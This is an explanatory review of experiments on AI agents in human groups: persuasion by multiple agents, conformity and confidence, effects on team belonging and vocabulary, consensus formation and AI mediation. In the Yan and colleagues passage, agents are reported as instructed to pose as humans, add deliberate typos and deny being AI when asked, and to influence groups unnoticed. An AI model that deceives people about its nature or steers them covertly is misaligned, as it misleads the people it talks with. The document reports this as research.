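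When the agents disagreed with people's views, people with three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while people with one agent moved 0.16 points away. Five agents were not significantly more persuasive than one, and some people in the five-agent group moved further from the agents' position. Song and colleagues suggest that people felt five opponents threatened their freedom to decide and so resisted, a response psychologists call reactance. The experiment found no evidence that five agents persuade more than three, but with about 30 people per condition, it was too small to establish that they persuade less.

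People's written answers suggest that pressure explains the difference. One person facing one agent (3%) reported feeling pressure to agree, as did four facing three agents (12%) and six facing five (20%). Scores on a questionnaire about normative influence, such as feeling obliged to agree, also rose, from 2.9 out of 7 with one opposing agent to about 3.8 with three or five. Informational influence did not change significantly, and the share of people who found the opposing arguments convincing showed no trend (32%, 27% and 36%). The early experiments on computers lacked this kind of evidence for normative influence, although the evidence relies on people's own accounts.

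Some of the pressure may have come from how the host agent led the discussion. One participant recalled a remark that "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree", which "made me feel like an outsider". A host that summarised the arguments without saying how many agents agreed might have produced less pressure. The people with five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and within that group younger people tended to report more pressure. Age can't explain the result for three agents, since those participants were as old as the people with one.

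### A majority, a lone dissenter and dissent that spreads

Agents in a group may also disagree with each other. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, put each of 127 people in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. For some people, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. For the rest, one agent opposed their view at first, a second joined it in round three and the third in round four.

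Each person discussed a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and a value statement, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. They gave their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100 before the discussion and after each of four rounds. The coefficients of the statistical model imply these average changes in opinion over the four rounds:

| Agents opposing the person | Facts: distance moved | Facts: net shift towards opponents | Values: distance moved | Values: net shift towards opponents |
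|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 31 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| One of three | 24 | 13 | 11 | −2 |
| One, then two, then three | 18 | 3 | 11 | −5 |

On factual questions, a unanimous group of agents moved people furthest from their first answer, but in different directions. Of the 41 people, ten moved steadily towards the agents, seven moved steadily away and 24 went back and forth. Lee and Lee describe the net shift as close to zero, although their model's estimate is about 12 points. The majority had no clear advantage over a lone dissenter in persuading people, and none of the differences in net shift between conditions was statistically reliable. The study had no condition without agents, so some of the shift may only be drift towards the middle of the scale, as with the simulated residents.

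After one round, people facing the unanimous group had already moved significantly further than people in the spreading condition. Their lead over people in the lone-dissenter condition became significant in round three. But the lone-dissenter and spreading conditions were identical for the first two rounds, so any difference between them up to that point is chance. The gap between them in the table, 24 versus 18 points, includes those rounds, so it deserves little weight.

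On value questions, the number of opponents made no detectable difference. The results of Song and colleagues on social issues are compatible with this, because their effect appeared for whether violent video games promote violence, which is partly a factual question, and not for whether self-driving cars should be allowed on roads. If the pattern holds, agreement among agents would affect the committee's prediction of late deliveries more than its view of how much punctuality matters.

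The lone-dissenter condition tests an idea from the psychologist Serge Moscovici, who argued that a consistent minority makes people re-examine an issue and can change their beliefs more deeply than a majority does. On the factual question, 14 of 43 people moved steadily towards the dissenter's view, and some wrote that it had made them check their facts. A half-hour session can't show whether these changes last. The other two agents supported the person's view, so the experiment also doesn't show what effect one agent has when it faces four people who agree, as it would on the committee.

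### Confidence without new evidence

People also became surer of their answers. On factual questions, confidence rose by an average of about 16 points when the group unanimously opposed them, 10 when there was a lone dissenter and 20 when dissent spread. With a unanimous group, the change in confidence levelled off after the second round. When dissent spread, confidence kept changing until the end, and it finished 0.77 standard deviations higher than with a lone dissenter.

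The agents' agreement was not evidence about the facts, because the software chose their sides based on the person's first answer. Someone who correctly denied that koalas are bears faced the same opposition as someone who got it wrong. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information stays the same. That may be right, but the agents wrote new messages in every round, and some participants said that specific dates and definitions had convinced them. Part of the rise could therefore be a reasonable response to new facts. Having one agent present all the messages, as Song and colleagues did in their study, would separate the effect of agreement from the effect of new information.

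Participants' written explanations suggest why the same agreement moved people in different directions. Some people who saw the agents as independent treated their agreement as a reason to reconsider. One person wrote, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something." Others thought the agents repeated themselves or ignored replies, concluded that they were coordinated, and held their own views more firmly. Some people dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously.

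Participants gave these explanations afterward, and someone who resisted for another reason might also call the agents scripted. An experiment could test the explanation by truthfully telling a randomly chosen group of participants that their agents run on one model, and the rest that theirs run on three.

The suspicious participants were right about the agents, which all ran on GPT-4o and had instructions about which side to take. But that suspicion doesn't justify moving further away from their position. It is more sensible to weigh the arguments of three copies once, as if they came from a single agent.

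### Do people conform less to machines?

Neither experiment included a majority of people for comparison, so neither can settle this. Lee and Lee see a similarity to Asch's results, in which the majority swayed many students but not all. The comparison is loose, since Asch's students answered easy questions aloud in front of the group, while these participants moved a slider in private and often didn't know the answer. Lee and Lee also review evidence from groups of robots. Robots that act in unison can increase pressure but don't always produce conformity, and people seem to see robots as a group only when there are at least three.

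Song and colleagues argue that people treat agreement among humans as a sign of accuracy, but see several agreeing agents as one system repeating itself. If so, a majority of agents should have little extra effect on factual questions, where evidence matters most. Yet those are the questions where Lee and Lee found that the majority made a difference.

The case that people *should* give a majority of agents less weight is stronger. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions on the same kinds of question where nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The estimate for people is probably too high, because it counts the human majority's answer as correct and assumes that the ten are strangers who have never influenced each other, whereas colleagues on a committee have more in common.

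A direct test would show everyone the same messages from three participants and randomise whether the messages are labelled "person" or "AI agent". As in other tests of reliance, the messages should be right on some questions and wrong on others.

### Reading agreement among agents

Suppose three agents rate the supplier at 78, 80 and 83. Before treating this as confirmation, the committee can work through four steps:

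1. Find out which model each agent runs on. If it is the same one, count the three as roughly one opinion, whatever their names and personas. If the models come from different companies, a correlation of 0.4 would make them worth about 1.7.
2. List what each agent has read. Three different models will repeat the same error if it is in the file they share. Giving agents partly different documents helps a little. In the model in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), three agents that share three-quarters of their reading have an average with 17% less error variance than three that read identical files.
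3. Check whether the agents saw each other's ratings. Agents often conform to one another, and in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) the variance of their scores typically fell to half or less over five rounds. If they did see each other's ratings, use the ones they gave beforehand. If nobody kept those, run the agents again separately.
4. Look for shared mistakes. With enough past cases, the committee could calculate *r* itself, but Kohli's estimates took about 200 cases to settle, which is far more than a committee that rates ten suppliers a year will have. Gorbett and colleagues offer a check that needs no known answers. Ask each agent separately whether the supplier will deliver the next order on time, and then whether it will deliver it late. Two agents that say yes to both have certainly shared an error. In written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false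 claims that both models accepted. It misses the cases where both agents are consistently wrong.

If the three ratings come from the same model reading the same file, a fourth agent of the same kind will add almost nothing. The committee would learn more by calling one of the supplier's former customers.

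## Checking what the agent does to relations among the people

The four committee members will have to rate other suppliers together after this one, so it matters whether the agent changes how they treat each other. The measures of trust and persuasion can't detect such a change, because they compare people with the agent. To detect it, the organisers have to compare how people treat each other in committees that have an agent and committees that don't.

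### What to record

A transcript and a short private questionnaire supply most of the evidence:

| What to record | How |
|---|---|
| Speaking shares | Each member's share of the words, with and without the agent's words in the total |
| Replies between people | Whose message each message answers |
| Shared vocabulary | Which word members use for a thing, and who used it first |
| Psychological safety | Questions such as whether it is safe to take a risk in the group |
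| Belonging | Whether members feel valued, accepted and connected |
| Status | Whether members feel that everyone has an equal voice |

Counting turns alone can miss uneven participation. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) compared teams of three people with teams of two people and an AI. The teams did not differ significantly in turns, but words were more unevenly spread in the teams with an AI.

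The count of replies to the agent needs a baseline, because an agent that writes a lot of messages will get a lot of replies. In an invented example, each of the four members writes 12 messages and the agent writes 24. Each member then sees 36 messages from colleagues and 24 from the agent, so a member who was equally likely to reply to any message would send 40% of their replies to the agent. If the real figure is 60%, members are replying to the agent more than its share of the messages would predict.

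The questionnaire should have separate questions about the people and about the agent. Items in the standard scale for psychological safety refer to "this team", so a member might give a low score only because the agent was rude.

### How software scores a conversation

Researchers with many transcripts often use software for a first pass. Group Communication Analysis, a method published in 2019, turns each message into a vector (a list of numbers) so that messages on similar subjects have vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two messages is close to 1 if their vectors point the same way and close to 0 if the messages are unrelated.

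SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes the method's six measures, which include participation, or how much a person contributes. Responsivity is how far a person picks up what others have said. The software calculates it as the average similarity between that person's messages and the others' recent ones. Social impact is the reverse, how far the others pick up what that person said. Internal cohesion is how similar a person's messages are to their own earlier ones, and communication density is the amount of meaning per turn.

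For newness, the software splits each message's vector into a part that earlier messages already cover, with length *g*, and a part that they don't, with length *n*:

newness = n / (n + g)

Suppose the committee has been discussing price, and a member writes that the supplier is cheap but faces a lawsuit. The price is old information and the lawsuit is new. If *g* is 3 and *n* is 4, the message scores 4/7, or 0.57.

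These scores measure overlap in subject matter, which is only part of responding to someone. The software rates "Late deliveries ruined us" and "late deliveries never hurt us" as very similar. It rates "Good point, go on" as unresponsive, though that reply may be what makes a colleague feel heard. The organisers should therefore read a sample of the transcripts themselves.

### Friendly and rude agents in disguise

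Yan and colleagues put supportive or contrarian agents into groups of three without telling anyone beforehand. The groups ranked items for surviving a plane crash in winter, decided whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or invented a film plot. The agents wrote short messages with deliberate spelling mistakes and denied being an AI if asked.

People could barely tell the agents from the humans. They identified 30.8% of the agents as AI, but they also mistook 27.6% of the humans for AI. The agents had been instructed to sound human, which probably explains part of the difference from Ju and Aral's experiment, where nearly everyone paired with an agent recognised it as one.

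After the discussion, people rated the group's psychological safety. Two raters who did not know which groups had an agent scored the quality of each chat. The table compares groups of two people and one agent with groups of three people, in standard deviations:

| Task | Contrarian agent: safety | Contrarian agent: discussion quality | Supportive agent: safety | Supportive agent: discussion quality |
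|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plot | −0.67 | −0.86 | +0.15 | +0.59 |
| Self-driving car | −0.07 | −0.12 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Survival ranking | −0.31 | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.73 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that contrarian agents reduced both safety and discussion quality, but a single contrarian agent had large effects only in the film plot task. In that task, the median safety score was 35 out of 49 with one contrarian agent and around 40 with supportive ones. A supportive agent improved discussion quality by a similar amount in all three tasks, but its effect on safety was not statistically significant.

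These groups had one person fewer than the all-human groups. Comparing the two personas with each other avoids this problem, since both kinds of group had two people. Discussion quality was 1.45 standard deviations higher with the supportive agent than with the other persona for the film plot, and nearly 0.8 higher for each of the remaining tasks.

It is less clear whether the quality scores reflect how the people treated each other. The raters did not know which messages came from an agent, so they scored those too. Their guidelines gave the lowest mark for engagement to chats in which "ideas are ignored or dismissed", and the contrarian agent had instructions to "challenge or dismiss suggestions". An agent that followed its instructions would have lowered the score even if the two people had treated each other well. The safety questions have a similar weakness, because safety also fell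 in film-plot groups of one person and two contrarian agents, where there were no relations among people to damage.

The experiment is also a poor test of disagreement alone, because the contrarian agent had instructions to be blunt, abrupt and sometimes annoyed, with remarks like "whatever". A committee could ask an agent to question its assumptions politely, but no participant in this experiment worked with an agent like that.

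Most groups with agents showed no clear gain or loss in individual performance. The main exception was in the survival task, where people who had worked with another person and a contrarian agent improved their own rankings by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people from all-human groups. Yan and colleagues see a trade-off between a pleasant atmosphere and good analysis, but the evidence that any one group experienced both the harm and the gain is weak, because the clear harm was in the film plot task and the gain was in the survival task. Two supportive agents also improved survival rankings, by about 0.62 standard deviations, which suggests that the gain did not require friction.

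#### What the agents' words explain

Yan and colleagues also analysed the agents' language with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories such as positive emotion and conflict. Supportive agents used more positive and helpful language than the humans did, while contrarian agents used more negative and moralising words. A statistical model then estimated how much of the persona's effect went through nine such categories:

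| Outcome | Effect of an all-contrarian persona through the nine categories | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.09 | −0.56 |
| Discussion quality | −0.25 | −0.89 |

The word categories account for about a seventh of the effect on safety and a fifth of that on quality, and neither share is clearly different from zero. The strongest single link was that contrarian agents used fewer positive-emotion words, which was associated with poorer discussions.

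Yan and colleagues suggest that most of the effect on safety came from non-linguistic cues such as turn-taking or the timing of replies. This is hard to accept, because both personas followed the same schedule and could only write text. More likely, counting words misses much of what makes a message unpleasant. "Really?" contains no hostile word but can discourage someone from making another suggestion.

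The persona effects remained after Yan and colleagues accounted for how well each person had spotted the agents. They call this a "social blindspot", meaning that an agent can influence a group whose members don't recognise it as an AI. Unlike the analysts who followed their agent's lean without noticing it, people in these groups must have noticed the unpleasant atmosphere, because they reported lower safety. But many of them didn't realise that a machine had caused it.

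### A talkative agent and one person fewer

SmarterArticles describes an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues that looked more directly at how people respond to each other. In autumn 2025, students at the University of California, Irvine, had about 18 minutes to discuss whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Halfway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings. Seventeen teams had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI that played a teammate called "Clever Lamarr".

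The AI talked the most in all 16 of its teams, but its messages had less newness and density than the students' messages. These two results are partly connected, because the more someone says, the more likely the next message is to repeat something. The students still took up what the AI said about as much as they took up each other's points. But they were less responsive than students in all-human teams and felt less that they belonged:

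| Average per student | Two students and an AI | Three students |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Belonging | 4.58 | 5.27 |

The first two rows are nearly the same finding. When one student picks up another's point, responsivity rises for the student who responds and social impact rises for the student who made the point, so the two averages tend to fall together. The difference in belonging was borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests. Students with an AI also reported lower status, and that difference was clearer.

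Nixon and colleagues call the AI a potential "relational displacer", meaning that people may turn to it when they would otherwise have turned to each other. The study's design makes this hard to establish because it both added an AI and removed a student. Someone with two human teammates has more people to feel accepted by than someone with one, whether or not an AI is present.

A third set of teams, with two students and no AI, would help distinguish between the two explanations. If those students averaged 5.27 for belonging, the AI would account for the whole 0.69 gap. If they averaged 4.58, the loss of a teammate would account for all of it.

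Some of the other results may help to separate the two:

- **Individual students talked less in teams with an AI.** SmarterArticles points out that with one student fewer, each would be expected to talk more. But Group Communication Analysis normally scores participation against an equal share of the conversation. If an AI takes more than a third, the two students must average less than a third each, so the lower score may be simple arithmetic.
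- **The gap did not grow during the session.** Nixon and colleagues conclude that the social cost is immediate. A missing teammate would also make a difference from the first message, so this result fits both explanations.
- **Students felt less valued in teams where the AI talked more.** Every one of these teams had two students, so group size can't explain the correlation of −0.52. This is the best evidence against the AI, but with 16 teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.8. The direction is also uncertain, because an AI's share rises automatically when two students have little to say to each other.

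Yan and colleagues provide some evidence that having one fewer person in a group does not always lower people's ratings of it. People in groups of two people and a supportive agent felt no less safe than people in groups of three. But participants took about half of the agents in that experiment for humans, so many of the participants would not have felt that a person was missing.

Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the experiment tested only one agent, which ran on the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and could write at most 50 tokens (about 40 words) at a time. Graffius argues that a differently designed agent would plausibly avoid the problem, but concedes that nobody has tested this. The experiment had no strong measure of the quality of the teams' decisions, so the AI might have improved those decisions while the students felt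 worse.

An earlier experiment with a different kind of task found a similar drop in how much people talked. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams controlled a vehicle together, and here too an AI took a person's place in some of the teams. People in those teams spoke less than people in all-human teams, and the AI spoke more often and for longer than its human teammates.

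### Borrowed words

Vocabulary can help trace an agent's influence on conversations it takes no part in. If the committee's agent calls late deliveries "slippage" and members use the word at lunch a week later, they may have picked it up from the agent. But they might have used it anyway, since people working on the same task often need the same words. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments designed to separate these explanations.

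In the first, 97 people answered five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it warm and empathetic for some people, chosen at random, and formal for the rest. Each person then talked about the task for five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

Riedl and colleagues counted how many of a person's spoken words had also appeared in that person's ChatGPT session, then repeated the count using the session of a randomly chosen person who had used the other version. The difference between the two counts reflects words that belong to one style, such as "sorry" or "regarding", because words the task requires, such as "issue", appear in both sessions and cancel out.

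People reused an average of 3.00 words per utterance from their own session, compared with 2.79 from the other person's (p = 0.02). The AI's style therefore added about one word in every five utterances. The effect is small, but the method leaves out any influence that the two versions had in common. What people *wrote* about their approach to complaints did not differ significantly between the two versions.

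#### Twenty teams and a puzzle master

The second experiment had 20 teams of three or four people, who spent 40 minutes on a video call working out which arrangements of gems put a curse on a treasure chest. Every few minutes, they heard a recorded hint from a voice introduced as an AI "Puzzle Master". The hints were either helpful or unhelpful (some of the unhelpful ones were false), and the voice was either human or robotic. The assistant could not hear or answer anyone, so it was much less of a teammate than the agents in the other experiments.

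To separate its effect from the task's, Riedl and colleagues compared things the assistant had just mentioned with things it had not. Suppose that after a hint about "gems", the share of mentions that use the assistant's word rises from 40% to 55%. Over the same few minutes, the share for things it did not mention rises from 50% to 59%. The second rise shows how much the team's language was changing anyway, so the effect of the hint is 15 − 9 = 6 percentage points. These percentages are invented, but 6 points was also the real average for the main terms of the puzzle. The coefficients of the statistical model imply large differences between the four assistants:

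| Assistant | Rise in use of its main terms, in points |
|---|---|
| Human voice, helpful | 15 |
| Human voice, unhelpful | 11 |
| Robotic voice, helpful | 6 |
| Robotic voice, unhelpful | −1 |

Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned. This is solid evidence that the assistant affected what they paid attention to, though hints are meant to do that.

The evidence on cohesion is much weaker. Riedl and colleagues counted pronouns, because groups that often say "we" tend to be closer. Teams with the unhelpful human voice rarely said "we", while teams with the unhelpful robotic voice showed the strongest signs of cohesion. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people easily treat an unhelpful robot as an outsider, which brings them together. This is plausible, but each version had only five teams and the counts pool all five teams' pronouns, so one talkative team could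 have produced the pattern. Members' questionnaire answers about whether they agreed on a strategy also differed between versions (p = 0.04), but that test treated the 69 people as independent even though they worked in 20 teams.

The results show that an AI's choice of words and topics carries over into human conversation. Neither experiment included people who worked without an AI, so the results don't show whether having one makes teams more or less cohesive. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have a similar effect, but they worry more about AI because its output is harder to check in advance.

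#### Did distrust protect people?

Most people in the second experiment did not trust the assistant, and 77% did not regard it as a member of the team. They still adopted some of its words, so distrust did not reliably protect them from its influence. Bad advice did not reliably prevent that influence either. The unhelpful assistant with a human voice had nearly as much effect on the main terms as the helpful one, and only the unhelpful assistant with a robotic voice had no effect.

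Riedl and colleagues conclude that the influence is largely unconscious and does not depend on trust. The data do not establish that it is largely unconscious, because a team may knowingly adopt a convenient name for something that had none. Showing that it does not depend on trust would require comparing people who trusted the assistant with people who did not, with trust assigned at random. People can also use an agent's word without accepting its opinion. Committee members could call late deliveries "slippage" and still think the agent's rating of 80 is absurd.

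### Why some agents seem to help and others to harm

The supportive agents improved discussions, while the AI in the climbing experiment made students less responsive to each other. Yan and colleagues had raters judge the whole chat, and Nixon and colleagues measured how people responded to each other. Neither study measured both, so the same group could show both effects. The robot that encouraged outsiders had a similarly mixed effect.

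The agents also behaved differently. Those in disguise checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted half the time, or around 12 messages in ten minutes, and they could not post more than three in a row. The supportive ones were instructed to ask the others what they thought. The AI in the climbing experiment talked more than any student in its team. An agent that speaks briefly and asks questions may well leave people more room to respond to each other, but to establish this, a trial would have to randomly assign how much the agent talks.

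People who used AI in *The Cybernetic Teammate* reported more enthusiasm, but that is a different benefit from better relations with colleagues, because someone can enjoy a task more while paying less attention to a colleague. For the supplier committee, the most useful comparison would be between four people with no agent, four with a quiet agent and four with a talkative one.

### After the first meeting

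All of these effects were measured in single sessions and may change over time. *Out of sync* (2026) followed student teams for five weeks, each with either a supportive or a "cognitive" agent. Teams with the supportive agent at first rated their collaboration lower and expressed less positive emotion when discussing it, but they later overtook the other teams on both measures. Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful, yet used words like "teammate" more often in their reflections. Researchers would have wrongly judged the cognitive agent better for collaboration if they had stopped after the first week, and would not have seen the change if they had asked only about helpfulness.

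An agent can also affect relations outside the meeting if people ask it for help instead of asking a colleague. *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than a thousand desk workers. The more they turned to AI instead of a teammate, the less they trusted each other and the less able they were to coordinate. The survey can't show which came first, since people who already distrust their colleagues have good reason to ask an AI.

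Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the AI can be the cause in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly to get things done, not for company. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, spent more time socialising and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. The experiment covered individuals in daily life, so it doesn't show what happens in a team. A committee could easily check for the same effect by having its members note how often they ask each other for help between meetings, starting a few weeks before the agent arrives.

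## Following what the whole group comes to believe

Suppose the supplier committee ends a meeting with all five ratings, including the agent's, between 58 and 62. The people started at 40 and the agent at 80, so each side moved about halfway towards the other. A second committee could agree just as closely on 42 because its agent gave way, and a third on 78 because its people did. Organisers who record only how closely each committee agrees can't tell these outcomes apart, so they also need to record who moved towards whom and whose ideas the agreement contains. The committee that settled on 42 may still have adopted its agent's way of counting late deliveries, and may use it for every later supplier.

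### Measuring agreement, movement and content

Ratings are easy to compare, but groups also agree on wording and reasons. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, measured all three aspects in text. For agreement, software scores how similar each pair of members' final descriptions is, using vectors as Group Communication Analysis does. Consensus strength is the average:

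consensus strength = sum of the similarities of all pairs / number of pairs

For movement, each side's starting point is the average of its members' first descriptions. Each member then gets a score:

movement = first distance from the other side's starting point − final distance from it

If the agent opens at 80 and a committee member goes from 40 to 60, the member's distance from the agent's opening position falls from 40 points to 20, which counts as a movement of 20 points.

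For content, the measure takes the words that appear in every one of the last five rounds. It counts how often agents and people used each word in the three rounds from its first appearance, and divides each count by that side's share of the group. If the results are A for agents and H for people, then

agents' contribution = A / (A + H)

Suppose a third of a group are agents, and in those three rounds the agents use "triangle" six times and the people use it four times. A is 6 ÷ ⅓ = 18 and H is 4 ÷ ⅔ = 6, so the agents' contribution is 18/24, or 75%. A contribution of 50% means that agents and people used the word equally often per head. The measure is based on who used a word early, which doesn't prove that the others copied it.

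Chen and colleagues used software to sort all the descriptions into clusters with similar content, then scored ideas in the same way. The conceptual–lexical ratio is the agents' contribution to ideas divided by their contribution to words. A ratio above 1 means the agents shaped the group's ideas more than its vocabulary, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

### Forty rounds with an abstract shape

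Each group had 24 participants, who described the same tangram, a figure made of flat geometric pieces, for 40 rounds. In every round, the software paired them at random. Each partner wrote one English sentence about the figure, then saw the other's sentence and a similarity score. The score determined the human participants' pay. These participants came from Chinese universities and knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not which ones or how many. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can read images.

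| Share of agents | People | Agents | Final consensus strength | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | Agents (could be chance) |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | People |

Agreement was 8% higher with three agents than in the all-human group, 23.1% lower with eight and 14.5% lower with 12, but it recovered with 18. Chen and colleagues describe three stages: a few agents help people to agree on human terms, a moderate share disrupts agreement, and a large share restores it on the agents' terms.

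The final descriptions differed as much as the scores. The group with three agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit", and the group with 18 on words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much they compared the figure to something real, the first group's descriptions scored 0.80 and the second's 0.05. Chen and colleagues argue, from older research, that newcomers find lists of parts harder to pick up than a comparison to a sitting rabbit, but they did not test this with newcomers.

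The conceptual–lexical ratio was 0.60 when a third of the group were agents, 1.24 at half and 1.27 at three quarters. Chen and colleagues stress that agents contributed 60.7% of the final words when they made up only a third of the group. But the formula already adjusts for group share, so this figure should be compared with 50%, which makes the agents' lead in vocabulary modest. Multiplying it by the ratio of 0.60 puts the agents' contribution to ideas in that group at about 36%, less than the people's.

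### Why the agents had so much pull

The agents started out alike and changed little. Chen and colleagues had asked the same model to describe each candidate figure ten times, then chose from those whose descriptions had an average similarity of 0.65 to 0.70. So the agents' descriptions were probably about as similar at the start as those of 24 people were after 40 rounds. People also adopted their partners' wording more than agents did in the first 20 rounds. If one side stays put and the other adjusts, the group ends up near the side that stayed put, as in the averaging models.

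Three further groups, each with eight agents, tested this explanation:

| Agents | Final consensus strength | Conceptual–lexical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to take up their partners' wording | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Weaker model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Agents had more influence on the group's ideas when they were more stubborn and less when they were more yielding, but the stubborn ones left the group less united. With the weaker model, the dip in agreement disappeared. Chen and colleagues suggest that people converged among themselves because this model couldn't keep its wording steady from round to round. If they are right, the outcome doesn't depend only on the share of agents.

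People also adopted wording they did not much like. In the closing questionnaire, people in the group with 18 agents agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three. Overall, people were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it. In the group with 18 agents, this reluctance faded and even reversed. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to conformity pressure, because people were more willing to adopt sentences close to the group's average.

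Pay is a simpler explanation. A person in that group met an agent in about 31 of the 40 rounds, and each round paid between −1 and +2 yuan depending on the match. Writing like the agents therefore earned the most, whether or not a person thought geometric descriptions were better. People drive on the same side of the road for much the same reason, without being persuaded that it is better or fearing anyone's disapproval. The reluctance is also hard to interpret, because people guessed who was an AI partly from the sentence itself and may have disliked geometric lists. Randomly labelling the same sentences "human" or "AI" would separate reactions to AI from reactions to the wording.

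### One group per condition

The number of people in each of the five conditions matches a single group of 24 at that share of agents, so each condition ran only once. Chen and colleagues report very small p-values, but they calculated them by treating members of the same group as independent observations. Nobody knows how much two all-human groups would differ on this task, so the 8% rise could be ordinary variation, perhaps because one group happened to come up with the rabbit early.

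The dip has somewhat better support. All three groups with eight agents on the stronger model ended well below the all-human group, even though the agents' instructions differed between groups. But every comparison uses the same all-human group, and if that group happened to agree unusually well, all three dips look larger than they really are.

The average also combines three kinds of pair. With 18 agents and six people, 153 of the 276 pairs are two agents and only 15 are two people. If the agents matched each other at 0.9 and every other pair matched at 0.5, the average would be 0.72, almost exactly the reported figure, even though people matched each other and the agents at only 0.5. Pairs of one person and one agent are most common in the middle conditions (46% and 52% of pairs, against 23% and 39% at either end). The average could therefore dip in the middle and recover afterwards because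 the mix of pairs changed, even if people and agents remained two separate camps throughout.

The movement scores are evidence that the people did shift, but they have their own bias. The people's starting point is an average of scattered descriptions, so it is closer to everyone than the agents' tight cluster is, and people therefore had further to move. Reporting the similarity among the people alone would avoid most of these problems.

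The experiment is good evidence that a mixed group can agree strongly on terms that came from its agents and that its people like less. It can't show at what share of agents this happens, and Chen and colleagues expect the boundaries to depend on the model. In a committee of four people and one agent, agents make up 20%, which is between the share at which agreement rose and the share at which it fell most, so we can't predict from these results how it would behave. Running the five main conditions ten times each would take 790 people, fewer than Yan and colleagues recruited for their experiment on supportive and contrarian agents.

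### The agent as mediator

An agent can also affect a group's conclusion without joining the argument. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial in which one person in a divisive political chat had an AI assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. The person's partner reported a better conversation, and neither side's policy positions changed.

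Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, went further with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

1. About five people each write down, in private, their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
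3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the software holds a simulated election to choose which to show them.
4. The people rank the statements and criticise the winner, and the system produces revised versions.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators by 56% to 44%. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but were not professionals. Agreement, which Tessler and colleagues measured as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, grew by about eight points on average. In one sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. The convergence may be due more to the procedure than to the AI, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

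Agreement, opinion change and the content of the statements again followed different patterns. Opinions moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20–26%. But the revised statements gave more weight to minority views. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. A minority could therefore lose members even after reading a statement that gave its views more weight than its share of the group.

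*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) later tested plain AI summaries by asking models to summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented self-described minority views less well than other views. The Habermas Machine's results for minorities were more reassuring, perhaps partly because it uses a simulated election, which an ordinary summary lacks. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, credit that step with most of the support that the machine's statements won.

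Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects to the machine's design because it treats agreement as the goal, keeps people's contributions private, and limits them to supplying and rating opinions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement such a machine generates. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated these objections in 2024. They pointed out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their remaining disagreement fairly, and conceded that private mediation loses the chance to build relationships. It also creates a practical problem for a committee, because members who never talk to each other can't ask a colleague what she meant by "legal trouble".

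### Shifting a group without stating a view

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied live conversations with an AI facilitator. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money among three charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake across the experiments. In the larger experiment, 225 groups each had one round with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that followed a list of principles for good discussion.

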